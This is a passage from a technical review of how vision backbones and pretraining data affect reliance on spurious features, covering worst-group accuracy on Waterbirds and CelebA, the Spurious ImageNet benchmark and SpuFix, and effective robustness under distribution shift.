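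On CelebA, fine-tuning improved worst-group accuracy after DFR for every backbone. The best frozen backbone, a ConvNeXt XLarge pretrained on ImageNet-22k, reached 88.3%, the same as a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on 162,770 portraits. The best fine-tuned backbone, a ConvNeXt Large, was 4 points higher. So a strong backbone can make up for a lot of missing training on the new task.

The frozen results also help interpret the DFR line. On Waterbirds, a backbone's position on the line probably depends mostly on how good its pretrained features are. On CelebA, it also depends on how well the backbone learns from new portraits. This is a separate ability, though backbones with better pretrained features also seem to be better at it.

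### Other scores do not always follow

WGA is one way to measure the worst case, and Yang and colleagues compared it with several other scores in their benchmark of mitigation methods. It rose with accuracy on a test set that had the same number of images from each group, but tended to fall as worst-case precision rose. Precision for a class is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are right, such as the share of its "blond" answers that are right. Worst-case precision is the lowest precision for any class.

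CelebA has the clearest trade-off between WGA and worst-case precision. When the algorithms could use group labels, ERM had a WGA of 62.6% and a worst-case precision of 76.4%, while DFR had 90.4% and 63.2%. The class imbalance explains much of this. If 150 of 1,000 portraits show blond people, a model that finds 85% of them and wrongly calls 4% of the others blond has a precision of 79%. A model that finds 95% of them, probably including more of the men, but wrongly calls 9% of the others blond has a precision of 65%.

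On Waterbirds in the same benchmark, though, the two scores rise together. ERM got a WGA of 69.1% and a worst-case precision of 60.7%, while DFR got 91.0% and 77.5%. Half the landbirds in the test set are shown on water, so the shortcut causes many false "waterbird" predictions, and a model that stops using it improves on both scores. The trade-off seems to depend on the dataset, so Yang and colleagues' description of it as "fundamental" is too strong.

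These comparisons are mostly between algorithms on one backbone, so they don't contradict the 78-model results. But they do show that the classifier with the higher WGA isn't always the better choice, since a hospital that cares about false alarms could be worse off with it.

The benchmark also tests average accuracy as a criterion for when to stop training. Compared with the best possible stopping point, stopping at the highest average validation accuracy lowered WGA by 18.6 points on CelebA and 7.2 on Waterbirds. Stopping at the highest accuracy on the worse class, which needs no group labels, lowered it by only 5.0 and 0.8 points. Average accuracy may therefore be a poor way to choose among checkpoints of a single classifier, even if it ranks backbones well.

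Yang and colleagues also tested 11 pretrained backbones, all ResNet-50s or medium-sized vision transformers. Base WGA on Waterbirds ranged from 39.6% to 82.7%, and DFR WGA from 75.5% to 90.2%. The pretraining dataset had by far the biggest effect. A ResNet-50 with ordinary ImageNet pretraining did best after DFR, rising from 76.5% to 90.2%, while the transformer with the highest base WGA rose from 82.7% to 87.5%.

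No backbone did best on every dataset. That ResNet-50 had the best base WGA on the chest X-rays of CheXpert, at 59.2%, but only 25.0% on NICO++, a collection of objects in different settings, where the best transformer got 50.0%. NICO++ has just 50 test images per group, so one image changes a group's accuracy by 2 points. Base WGA also depended on the selection rule, with the same ResNet-50 dropping from 76.5% to 67.0% on Waterbirds when the researchers chose its settings without group labels.

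### Newer backbones

There is less evidence on newer backbones, and it is fragmentary. In 2026, Rammohan and colleagues tested DINOv2 models on center-cropped Waterbirds images. The smallest model had an average accuracy of 90.9% and a WGA of 78.7%, and the largest had 98.0% and 94.9%. At least within this family, WGA still rises with average accuracy, by a little over 2 points for each point.

The same experiments show that changing how images are cropped can also produce this pattern, even with the same backbone. With random crops, the smallest model got only 70.7% on average and 32.4% on the worst group. Both scores rose a great deal with center crops. The birds in Waterbirds tend to be near the center of the image, so a center crop removes background and keeps the bird.

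The closest evidence for DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, two of the stronger recent families, is average accuracy on unusual images rather than WGA. DINOv3 was trained on images alone, while SigLIP 2 also used captions. In *DINOv3* (2025), a linear probe on the largest SigLIP 2 model scored 89.1% on ImageNet, against 88.4% for DINOv3. DINOv3 scored higher on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that earlier classifiers misclassified, with 86.9% against 84.6%. It also led slightly on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and places, with 79.0% against 78.6%. These results suggest that a small lead in ordinary accuracy is no reason to expect a lead on harder images.

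*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) comes closest to repeating the accuracy test. It compares models' zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet with their zero-shot WGA on CelebA and UrbanCars. UrbanCars consists of composed pictures of city and country cars, each with two shortcuts, the background and a nearby object such as a traffic light or a cow. The average accuracy and the WGA come from different datasets, so they are not automatically linked. The conclusion stated in the title fits the older results for base WGA, since zero-shot models also have no head trained on balanced data.

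A model can have good features even if its zero-shot score is poor. In Rammohan and colleagues' experiments, OpenCLIP had a zero-shot WGA of 46.9% on Waterbirds. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), a CLIP model built on a ConvNeXt reached 88.9% with a method that retrains the head and gives more weight to images the first head misclassified. Because the two models differ, the gap between their scores is only a rough guide to what the head contributes. The paper also tests SigLIP 2 on pairs of vehicle types from NICO++, with results similar to those for CLIP.

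Four years after the 78-model comparison, *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), which retrains only the last layer, still found that ERM's worst-group accuracy ranged from 20% to 84% on Waterbirds and CelebA. Methods designed to protect the worst group averaged between 63% and 95%.

### Prediction and cause

Because the correlation holds across many models, someone with a similar set of candidates and enough group-labelled images to balance the groups could fine-tune each candidate, pick the most accurate, and expect its DFR WGA to be near the best available. They would need the group labels only to train the new head. Without group labels, the base WGA results apply, and the most accurate candidate could easily have a lower WGA than a less accurate one, as happened with ConvNeXt XLarge on CelebA.

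The correlation is much weaker evidence about why some backbones do better, because the models differ in several ways at once. In the 78-model pool, the older convolutional networks were pretrained only on ImageNet, while the backbones pretrained on ImageNet-22k were all ConvNeXts or transformers, many of them large. When a ConvNeXt beats AlexNet, the cause could be its architecture, size, pretraining data or a combination of these. Models from one family also tend to behave alike, so 78 models from a few families provide less evidence than 78 unrelated ones.

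The shared training recipe can also strengthen the correlation. A transformer that trains badly under it will probably score lower on both average accuracy and WGA, so its result supports the trend for a reason unrelated to what it learned in pretraining.

Higher average accuracy probably doesn't itself cause higher worst-group accuracy. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the head of a ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose while average accuracy fell, so one can improve without the other even when the backbone stays the same. The two probably rise together across backbones because features that represent the bird clearly help on every group.

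The correlation can also reverse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes experiments on digits whose color weakly predicted the label, with some training labels deliberately wrong. The test digits had correct labels and a weaker link to color. Models that did better on ordinary data also did better on the test digits when few training labels were wrong, but did worse when many were. The same reversal occurred with satellite photographs, but it went away when training stopped before the models had fitted all the wrong labels. A trend from clean benchmarks may therefore not hold on a dataset with many wrong labels.

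Identifying the cause requires comparing backbones that differ in only one respect. The 78-model pool has at least one such pair. ConvNeXt Large pretrained on ImageNet-22k alone reached a DFR WGA of 94.3% on Waterbirds after fine-tuning, and the version further trained on ImageNet reached 97.2%. The two had the same architecture, size and fine-tuning recipe, so the extra pretraining is the most likely reason for the difference. However, this is one pair on one dataset, and the gap is small enough that the comparison is worth repeating with new random seeds.

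## Does more pretraining data reduce spurious reliance on ImageNet?

Usually it does, but the number of extra images is a poor guide to how much. The main evidence is *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022), which scores 77 classifiers on photographs of shortcuts. Several of the networks appear both with and without extra pretraining, so the comparison is much cleaner than one between AlexNet and a ConvNeXt. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k, about 14 million pictures in roughly 21,000 classes, helped nearly every network that had a version trained only on ImageNet-1k, the ordinary ImageNet with its thousand classes. Collections of hundreds of millions or billions of pictures mostly helped no more than that. (Izmailov and colleagues call the same collection ImageNet-22k.)

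Neuhaus and colleagues also test for a different mistake than Waterbirds does. A classifier fails on Waterbirds when it misclassifies a bird in front of the wrong background. Neuhaus and colleagues use images without the object and check whether the classifier predicts its class anyway. They call a spurious feature harmful if it can trigger the class on its own.

### Finding the bird feeder

ImageNet has no group labels, so researchers had to identify its shortcuts before they could measure how much classifiers rely on them. In the hummingbird class, for example, about 15% of training images show a bird feeder and another 15% show part of one. A classifier that uses feeders to predict hummingbirds loses no accuracy on the ordinary test set, so test accuracy doesn't reveal the shortcut.

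Neuhaus and colleagues looked for such features in the head of a ResNet-50. The head's score for class k is

s_k(x) = Σⱼ w_kj e_j(x) + b_k,

where e_j(x) is the j-th feature, w_kj its weight for the class and b_k a constant. Before adding up the 2,048 products w_kj e_j(x), they kept them as a list, which shows how much each feature contributes to "hummingbird" for that image. They then ran a principal component analysis on the lists for all the hummingbird training images. This finds the direction in which the lists vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The score splits exactly into contributions from these components:

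s_k(x) = Σ_l α_l(x) + constant.

If some hummingbird pictures have feeders and others don't, one component is likely to track the feeder, and α_l(x) is then roughly how many points the feeder adds to the hummingbird score. Looking at single features is less effective because 2,048 features are shared by a thousand classes. Singla and Feizi took this approach in earlier work and found no shortcut for 46 of the 100 classes later included in the new dataset.

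To visualize a component, which is a direction in a space of numbers, the researchers started from a plain grey image and adjusted its pixels, within a limit, to make α_l as large as possible. With most networks the result looks like noise, so they used an adversarially robust network, which is trained on images altered to fool it and produces recognizable objects. For one of the hummingbird components, the resulting image showed a feeder and no hummingbird.

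For each class, they took the 128 components with the most variation and kept the ten whose generated images the network most confidently assigned to the class. A person then looked at each component's generated image, the five training pictures with the highest α_l, and heat maps of where the component was active. The component counted as spurious if all of these indicated that it responded to something other than the class object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 classes.

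The dataset, Spurious ImageNet, covers 100 of these features, each from a different class. For each feature, the researchers ranked the nine million photographs in OpenImages by α_l and picked 75 from the top of the list. Two people had to agree that each photograph showed the feature but not the class object, and at least two of four chosen classifiers had to predict the class anyway. The resulting 7,500 photographs show, for example, feeders without hummingbirds, graffiti without freight cars, and American flags without flagpoles. Some of the feeder photographs that the researchers collected as examples show bees, which are also an ImageNet class, but the classifiers still predicted "hummingbird".

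### What a score of 0.8 means

Suppose we take one hummingbird image from ImageNet's validation set and one photograph of a feeder with no hummingbird, and compare the probability of "hummingbird" that the classifier assigns to each. The AUC (area under the curve) is the share of such pairs in which the hummingbird image gets the higher probability. At 1.0 it always does, at 0.8 the feeder gets the higher probability in one pair out of five, and at 0.5 the classifier does no better than chance. A model's spurious score is its mean AUC over the 100 classes, or mAUC.

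Since none of the photographs contains the object, a classifier should easily reach an AUC of 1.0. But even with an AUC near 1.0, it can still misclassify many of them, because AUC only compares the probabilities it assigns to photographs with and without the object. For example, the shortcut for "quill" is handwriting, and a ConvNeXt-L pretrained on ImageNet-21k has an AUC of 0.93 on this class but classifies more than 70% of the handwriting photographs as quills. It is only slightly less confident about them than about real quills.

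ImageNet's own pictures can also cause a low AUC. All the photographs for "puck" are classified as pucks, with an AUC of 0.69. The puck in ImageNet's pictures is often tiny or not visible, so the networks seem to have learned hockey players and the edge of the rink instead. For a class like this, the backbone may not have a core feature to use.

### The same networks with and without ImageNet-21k

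The table lists the ten networks that Neuhaus and colleagues scored both when trained only on ImageNet-1k and when pretrained on ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. The last column is for versions that were pretrained on ImageNet-21k but not fine-tuned, so their outputs still cover all ImageNet-21k classes.

| Network | ImageNet-1k only | 21k, then 1k | 21k only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.802 | 0.892 | 0.939 |
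| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.848 | 0.907 | not measured |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 0.845 | 0.905 | not measured |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | 0.867 | 0.919 | not measured |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 0.846 | 0.892 | 0.919 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 | 0.929 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| DeiT3-S | 0.851 | 0.845 | not measured |
| DeiT3-L | 0.863 | 0.895 | not measured |

Nine of the ten models improve, and the average gain is 0.055. For ConvNeXt-L, the share of pairs in which the shortcut photograph scores higher falls from about 20% to 9%. DeiT3-S, a small transformer, gets slightly worse.

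Pretraining also makes these networks more accurate on ImageNet, but mAUC doesn't seem to simply follow accuracy. A ResNetV2-50 pretrained on ImageNet-21k has an accuracy of 84.0% and an mAUC of 0.887, while ConvNeXt-B trained on ImageNet-1k alone has 84.4% and 0.802. Accuracy doesn't predict mAUC well among the models without extra data either. A ResNet-101 with 82.8% accuracy scores 0.748, the lowest of the ordinary models, and a ResNet-50 with 81.2% scores 0.851.

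### Larger collections, similar scores

The next table groups the thousand-class classifiers by the data used to train them before or alongside ImageNet-1k. It leaves out two adversarially robust ResNet-50s (0.630 and 0.651) and two data sources with only one model each.

| Additional data | Models | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 0.748 | 0.83 | 0.882 |
| ImageNet-21k | 22 | 0.845 | 0.90 | 0.921 |
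| YFCC-100M, 100 million photographs | 3 | 0.804 | 0.82 | 0.833 |
| JFT-300M, 300 million images | 4 | 0.875 | 0.91 | 0.924 |
| Instagram, 1 billion images | 3 | 0.850 | 0.86 | 0.872 |
| LAION-2B, 2 billion captioned images | 4 | 0.858 | 0.87 | 0.912 |

ViT-L and ConvNeXt-L score no higher after pretraining on LAION-2B than on ImageNet-21k, even though LAION-2B is more than a hundred times larger. ViT-L, the best of the LAION-2B models, scores 0.912, against 0.914 after ImageNet-21k. ConvNeXt-L scores 0.858 or 0.879 after LAION-2B, depending on the image resolution, against 0.910 after ImageNet-21k. The two single models are both versions of EVA-G, a very large transformer. One was pretrained on the 400 million captioned images of LAION-400M and scores 0.911. The other was pretrained by masked image modeling, in which the network fills in hidden parts of images, and scores 0.919.

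More data seems to help within one kind of pretraining. Three ResNet-type networks appear in both the YFCC-100M and the Instagram rows, and all three score about 0.04 higher with the larger collection. The two collections also differ in content, so the improvement may not be due to size alone.

Differences of one or two hundredths between single models probably mean little. The four JFT-300M models are EfficientNets of increasing size, trained in much the same way, yet they score 0.924, 0.875, 0.907 and 0.914, and nobody has explained the drop to 0.875.

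### Labels for the shortcut

Neuhaus and colleagues think ImageNet-21k works well because it has separate classes for some of the shortcuts themselves, such as bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus trees (the shortcut for koalas).

This should matter because each training image's gradient changes the hummingbird score in proportion to p − y, the predicted probability of "hummingbird" minus the label, as in the linear example of Salman and colleagues. In ImageNet-1k, the feeder appears only in hummingbird pictures, where y is always 1, so training never lowers the hummingbird score because of a feeder. In ImageNet-21k, a picture labelled "bird feeder" has y = 0, so it lowers the hummingbird score as long as p is above zero. Adding a billion pictures would not weaken this shortcut if none of them showed a feeder without a hummingbird, or if the training signal didn't distinguish the two.

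Fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k again leaves the network without training images of feeders on their own. Neuhaus and colleagues scored 14 networks both as ImageNet-21k classifiers and after this fine-tuning, and 12 got worse, by 0.028 on average. ConvNeXt-L lost about a quarter of what it had gained. The other two, both Swin transformers, started at only 0.808 and 0.820 and rose to 0.877 and 0.898.

The classification head can cause this loss even if the backbone stays the same. Suppose an image of a feeder gets a logit of 8 for "bird feeder", 5 for "hummingbird" and 2 for the next class. With the feeder label available, the probability of "hummingbird" is about 1/(1 + e³), or 5%. If we delete that label and change nothing else, the probability rises to about 1/(1 + e⁻³), or 95%. So part of an ImageNet-21k classifier's high score comes from having a label for the feeder in its head. For someone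 building a new classifier on the backbone, 0.910 is a more realistic figure for ConvNeXt-L than 0.943.

Coverage is only part of the explanation. ImageNet-21k has separate classes for "flag" and "flagpole", and the ViT-B that still uses those classes does much better on flagpoles than its fine-tuned version. But even the ImageNet-21k classifiers have trouble telling a flag from a flagpole, perhaps because most pictures of one also contain the other, which would make the labels close to arbitrary. After fine-tuning, some models have an AUC as low as 0.5 on "flagpole", "bakery", "wing" or "pole". "Bookshop", whose shortcut is an ordinary storefront, also remains badly affected.

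The JFT-300M models are a bigger problem for the explanation. Their training method, Noisy Student, trains one network on labels that another assigns to unlabelled images, and those labels come from the same thousand ImageNet classes. The classes don't include "bird feeder", and the labelling network may well label feeders as hummingbirds. Yet an EfficientNet-B5 trained this way scores 0.924, compared with about 0.83 for the ImageNet-1k versions. That gain is almost as large as the one ConvNeXt-L gets from ImageNet-21k. Either the variety of the images or the other changes Noisy Student makes to training could explain it.

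### Evidence from outside the dataset

*On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023) separates the effect of labels from that of the number of images by changing one and keeping the other fixed, though it tests a change of style rather than a shortcut. Networks were pretrained on versions of ImageNet, fine-tuned on infographics and tested on sketches. When pretraining used all the images but merged the thousand classes into 232, effective robustness fell to about the level of a network without pretraining. When it used the original labels but only 25,000 to 150,000 images, at most an eighth of the collection, much of the advantage over no pretraining disappeared but some remained. In this case, keeping the fine labels preserved more robustness than keeping all the images. On photographs from wildlife cameras, the number of classes mattered much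 less.

Pretraining on a larger dataset should not remove a shortcut that is also common in that dataset. One example is a watermark in Chinese characters, apparently the names of carton factories, that runs across the middle of many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, added a similar watermark to every validation image. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but its accuracy on the carton pictures rose by 40 points because it had learned to associate the watermark with cartons.

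Li and colleagues measure the shortcut partly by this rise on carton pictures, the carton gap. Each row of the table compares networks of the same type and size. Every network was either fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k or trained on it from scratch.

| Network | Carton gap, ImageNet-1k only | Carton gap, larger pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| RegNet-32gf, 1 billion Instagram images | 32 points | 18 points |
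| ViT-B/32, CLIP's 400 million captioned images | 34 points | 16 to 24 points |
| ViT-H/14, 3.6 billion Instagram images | 30 points | 18 points |

Pretraining on more data roughly halves the gap but never closes it. The gap shrinks in every comparison, although there are only 50 carton images, so each one counts for 2 percentage points, and the training methods differ within each row. Li and colleagues also found watermarked cartons in LAION, which may be why pretraining on billions of web images doesn't remove this reliance on watermarks.

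The ViT-H pretrained on 3.6 billion images had a carton gap of 8 points when they trained only a new head on ImageNet-1k, and 18 points when they fine-tuned the whole network. This fits the ImageNet-21k results, in which further training on ImageNet-1k brought back some of the reliance on the shortcut. Across all thousand classes, however, the watermark reduced the fine-tuned version's accuracy by 3.1 points, compared with 4.9 points for the version with only a new head trained.

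*Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri et al., 2022) argues that a model's biases come mainly from what it learns from and much less from how it learns. The study ranked the ImageNet images in each class by how strongly they show the class's known shortcuts. It then compared the accuracy of 89 models on the ten images with the strongest shortcuts and the ten with the weakest, across 357 classes. Every model did worse on the images with the weakest shortcuts, by 10 to 30 points. The gap tended to be large for the same classes in different models, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models, and its variance was 3.1 times as large between classes as between models.

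The correlation is good evidence that networks trained on the same pictures pick up the same shortcuts. The factor of 3.1 is weaker evidence. A model's gap is averaged over 357 classes, while a class's gap depends on only 20 pictures, so some of the variation between classes is due to which pictures happened to be used. Every model in the study except the CLIP models had also learned from ImageNet, so the training data hardly varied enough to measure its effect. The CLIP models were unusually robust for their accuracy, but they differ from the rest in training objective as well as in data.

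### SpuFix, a correction without retraining

Once the spurious components are known, there is a much cheaper option than a new backbone. SpuFix, the correction that Neuhaus and colleagues propose, subtracts whatever the spurious components add to the score:

corrected s_k(x) = s_k(x) − Σ max(α_l(x), 0),

where the sum runs over the components that people marked as spurious for class k. If a feeder adds 5 points to the hummingbird score, SpuFix takes off 5 points. If the component lowers the score, SpuFix leaves it alone.

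The components come from one robust ResNet-50. To apply SpuFix to another network, the researchers find the direction in that network's weighted features that varies most closely with α_l over the training images of the class, and remove the positive contribution along it. This requires no new labels or training.

On the robust ResNet-50, SpuFix raises the mAUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowers accuracy by 0.6 points. The AUC for "flagpole" rises from 0.279 to 0.819. Before the fix, the network usually gave lone flags a higher flagpole score than real flagpoles. The effect is much smaller on other networks. For ConvNeXt-L trained on ImageNet-1k, the mAUC rises from 0.803 to 0.819. Over the ten networks in the first table, SpuFix adds 0.011 to the mAUC on average, and pretraining on ImageNet-21k adds 0.055.

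SpuFix even has an advantage in this comparison, because the same α_l values helped to select the test photographs. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore also collected 30 photographs of feeders, canal-side buildings (the shortcut for "gondola") and flags without using any model to choose them. The robust ResNet-50 wrongly predicted the class associated with the shortcut for 21 of them, and for 7 after SpuFix, so the correction works on new pictures. The small gains elsewhere may be due more to the transfer between networks than to the correction itself.

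Adding SpuFix to ImageNet-21k pretraining helps slightly, raising ConvNeXt-L's score from 0.910 to 0.913. SpuFix adds almost no overhead, so there is little reason not to use it, but it can only remove shortcuts that somebody has already found.

### Photographs that four classifiers helped to choose

Spurious ImageNet includes only photographs misclassified by at least two of four classifiers: the robust ResNet-50, a ResNeXt-101, an EfficientNet-B5 and a ConvNeXt-B. Models that resemble these four will therefore tend to score poorly, while a model that makes just as many mistakes on different photographs will score better than it should.

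This could exaggerate the benefit of pretraining. If the ConvNeXt-B was the version trained on ImageNet-1k, the dataset partly consists of that network's errors, and the ConvNeXts' ImageNet-1k scores are lower than they would be on a neutral sample. The two original ConvNeXts have the largest gains from ImageNet-21k in the table, 0.090 and 0.107. The other eight networks gain 0.044 on average, which is probably a safer estimate. Seven of those eight still improve, including transformers quite unlike the four classifiers, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

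All 322 spurious features come from a network trained on ImageNet-1k, so they are ImageNet-1k's shortcuts. Pretraining on a larger dataset may teach a backbone new shortcuts, which Spurious ImageNet has no photographs to test. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* makes this objection to testing CLIP on datasets built around ImageNet models, and introduces a set of animal photographs meant to expose shortcuts in CLIP's own training data. A high mAUC after pretraining on LAION-2B is therefore evidence of less reliance on ImageNet-1k shortcuts such as feeders and flags, but little evidence about reliance on shortcuts that only LAION contains.

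### Later tests

Later work on Spurious ImageNet has mostly addressed other questions. *Fine-Tuning Text-To-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation* (2024) replaces the photographs with generated pictures of the shortcuts for six of the classes. For every class except "flagpole", the generated pictures fooled four classifiers more often than the photographs did, even though nobody had selected the most effective ones. The errors evidently don't depend on how the original photographs were filtered. *From What to How* (2025) tests CLIP on 50 of the shortcuts. Larger models did better, and matching images to text was less vulnerable than using a linear classifier on the same image features.

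*SpurLens* (2025) tests multimodal language models on the same 100 classes. These models have seen far more data than any backbone in the 2022 comparison. The paper measures how much less often a model recognizes an object when a suspected cue is missing. For the tench, a fish, the largest gaps ranged from 5 points for GPT-4o-mini to 22 points for Llama 3.2. Both models date from 2024, and the cue was reeds in both cases. Each figure is the largest gap among 32 candidate cues, so chance inflates it somewhat, but gaps of around 20 points are too large to dismiss as chance. They suggest that much more data had not removed the problem by 2024.

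Two studies from 2025 test backgrounds in general instead of particular shortcuts. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 326 models on nine measures. One measure, object focus, is high if a model stays accurate when the background is swapped for one from another class. Matched models scored slightly higher when trained on ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet-1k, with object focus rising from 0.93 to 0.95 for convolutional networks and from 0.94 to 0.95 for transformers, but neither difference was statistically significant. Scores this close to 1 left little room for improvement. Spurious ImageNet probably shows a clearer effect because it concentrates on the classes and features where ImageNet-1k models go wrong.

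Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, made the task harder by shrinking the object to a sixteenth of the image and pasting it onto a random background whose original object had been removed. With the object in the center, a ConvNeXt-Base pretrained on ImageNet-21k classified 20% of these images correctly, compared with 5% to 12% for four networks trained only on ImageNet-1k. The larger dataset may not explain this gap, because the ConvNeXt also has a different architecture, and Fatima and colleagues attribute its result to data augmentation, the random cropping and distortion of images during training. In the same study, a ViT-Base pretrained on CLIP's 400 million captioned images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k got only 7% right, compared with 9% for a plain ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1k.

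## Can pretraining correct a bias in the fine-tuning data?

Pretraining can correct a bias in the fine-tuning data only to a limited extent. It can raise worst-group accuracy (WGA) a great deal, but mostly by making the classifier better at the whole task. It does much less to stop the classifier from using a shortcut that works on the fine-tuning data. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) proposes as a rule of thumb that pretraining helps a model extrapolate to kinds of images missing from the fine-tuning data, but does not remove a bias in the data. On Waterbirds, ImageNet pretraining raises a ResNet-50's base WGA from 7% to 75%, which seems to contradict this rule.

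### In-support and out-of-support shifts

A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the images a classifier learned from and those it has to classify. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call a shift in-support if every test image could reasonably have come from the fine-tuning data. Suppose 90% of the cats in the fine-tuning photographs are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, and the test set reverses these proportions. This shift is in-support because the fine-tuning data already includes some outdoor cats and indoor dogs. If the classifier fails on the test set, it probably learned from the fine-tuning data to rely on the setting.

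A shift is out-of-support if some test images could not reasonably have come from the fine-tuning data, such as night photographs when every fine-tuning photograph shows daylight. By these definitions, Waterbirds and CelebA are in-support, since all four groups in each dataset appear in its training set.

Raw accuracy on the shifted images can't show whether pretraining has fixed a particular weakness, because a better model tends to do better on everything. Effective robustness corrects for this. Researchers first measure many models trained from scratch on both ordinary and shifted images and fit a line to the results. They then check how far a pretrained model lies above the line:

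predicted accuracy on shifted images = Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on ordinary images) + b)

effective robustness = actual accuracy on shifted images − predicted accuracy.

The fit gives a and b. Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, and Φ converts it back. This conversion usually makes the relationship between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on shifted ones closer to a straight line. If a is 1 and b is −1, a model with 84% accuracy on ordinary images is expected to get 50% on shifted ones. A model that gets 60% instead has an effective robustness of 10 points.

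### Why fine-tuning erases a good start

The theoretical part of the argument concerns logistic regression, in which a single list of weights w turns an input x into a score w·x. Pretraining supplies the initial weights, w_init, and gradient descent then minimizes the loss on the fine-tuning data. The theorem has two conditions. The fine-tuning inputs must all lie in a subspace W with fewer dimensions than the inputs themselves, which means that some kinds of variation never occur in the data. The loss must also have a minimum. With a suitable learning rate, the weights then converge to

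ŵ = w* + (the part of w_init orthogonal to W).

The first term, w*, lies inside W and depends only on the fine-tuning data. The second term is the part of the initial weights that is orthogonal to every fine-tuning input.

Gradient steps never change the part of the weights orthogonal to W, as in the linear example of Salman and colleagues. Inside W the loss is strictly convex and has one lowest point, so gradient descent reaches the same weights there from any starting point.

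A small invented example shows both parts. Suppose a classifier receives three numbers for each photograph:

- Bird: +1 if the bird looks like a waterbird, −1 if it looks like a landbird.
- Background: +1 for water, −1 for land.
- Night: 1 for a night photograph, 0 for a daytime one.

A positive score means "waterbird". The fine-tuning data are 100 daytime photos of waterbirds and 100 of landbirds. In each class, the bird number is right for 80% of photos and the background matches the class for 95%, and the two kinds of exception occur independently. The loss is lowest when the bird weight is ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 and the background weight is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. The night number is always 0 in these data, so fine-tuning doesn't change its weight.

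| Weights | Bird | Background | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Random start, after fine-tuning | 1.39 | 2.94 | 5 |
| Pretrained start | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Pretrained start, after fine-tuning | 1.39 | 2.94 | 0 |

The pretrained classifier starts out using only the bird, but it ends up with the same bird and background weights as the classifier with the random start. By day, both give a waterbird on land a score of about −1.6 and misclassify it as a landbird. They differ only at night, when a landbird on land gets −1.39 − 2.94 + 5 = 0.67 from the classifier with the random start, which misclassifies it as a waterbird, and −4.33 from the pretrained one, which classifies it correctly. Pretraining has helped with the unfamiliar lighting but has not reduced the reliance on the background.

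### What the theorem leaves out

In the theorem, pretraining changes only the initial weights, but a real backbone also determines the features that the head receives. Suppose a better backbone raises the bird number's accuracy from 80% to 99%, and the fine-tuning images stay the same. The best bird weight rises to ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.60, above the background's 2.94. The classifier now follows the bird number whenever it disagrees with the background, and accuracy on waterbirds on land rises from 0% to 99%.

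The theorem doesn't rule out that a different backbone could reduce spurious reliance, even when the shift is in-support. For a linear probe on frozen features, it has almost no bearing on the choice of backbone, since each backbone supplies different inputs. It also doesn't cover data that a linear rule can classify perfectly, because larger weights then always lower the loss further, so the loss has no minimum. This exclusion matters because large networks can often fit every training image. Cohen-Wang and colleagues treat the theorem as a source of intuition, and the evidence for the rule of thumb in real networks has to come from their experiments.

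### Tests on ImageNet

The first experiment compares two sets of new test images for ImageNet's classes. ImageNet-V2 contains photographs chosen to resemble the original test set, and ImageNet Sketch contains sketches. The researchers compared 55 models that were pretrained before being fine-tuned on ImageNet with a baseline of 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet (not the 78 that Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned).

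Some of the pretrained models had substantial effective robustness on the sketches, but none had more than 1.80 points on ImageNet-V2, even though the largest had a billion parameters and was trained on 2 billion captioned images. This fits the rule of thumb, but ImageNet-V2 isn't a clean test of bias. It doesn't target any particular shortcut, and models may do worse on it simply because its photographs are harder.

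The researchers therefore built four shifts of their own by altering ImageNet. In a tinted image, every pixel is 75% its original color and 25% one fixed color.

| Shift | Fine-tuning images | Test images | Effective robustness of pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint (in-support) | Half have their class's own tint, half a random tint | All have a random tint | Near zero |
| Label shift (in-support) | 500 of the classes supply 20% of images | The same classes supply 80% | Near zero |
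| Unseen tint (out-of-support) | No tint | Random tint | Substantial |
| Flip (out-of-support) | Upright | Upside down | Substantial |

The spurious tint is the closest of these to Waterbirds. The unseen tint uses the same colors, but nothing in training leads the network to learn them as a cue, and pretraining did help in that case. The pretrained models were two vision transformers of the same type, one from CLIP and one called AugReg, each fine-tuned in two or three ways. Training a linear probe first and then the whole network, which can protect pretrained features, made no real difference to the in-support results. One weakness is that the baseline is a single transformer measured at different points in its training, not a range of architectures.

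Fine-tuning can also be too light to overwrite the pretrained model. When fine-tuned with a low learning rate or few passes through the data, a CLIP model that began as a zero-shot classifier had substantial effective robustness even on the spurious tint. This makes sense because the zero-shot classifier had never learned to link tint with class. But these light settings generally gave lower accuracy on both the ordinary and the shifted images, so they are not much of a remedy.

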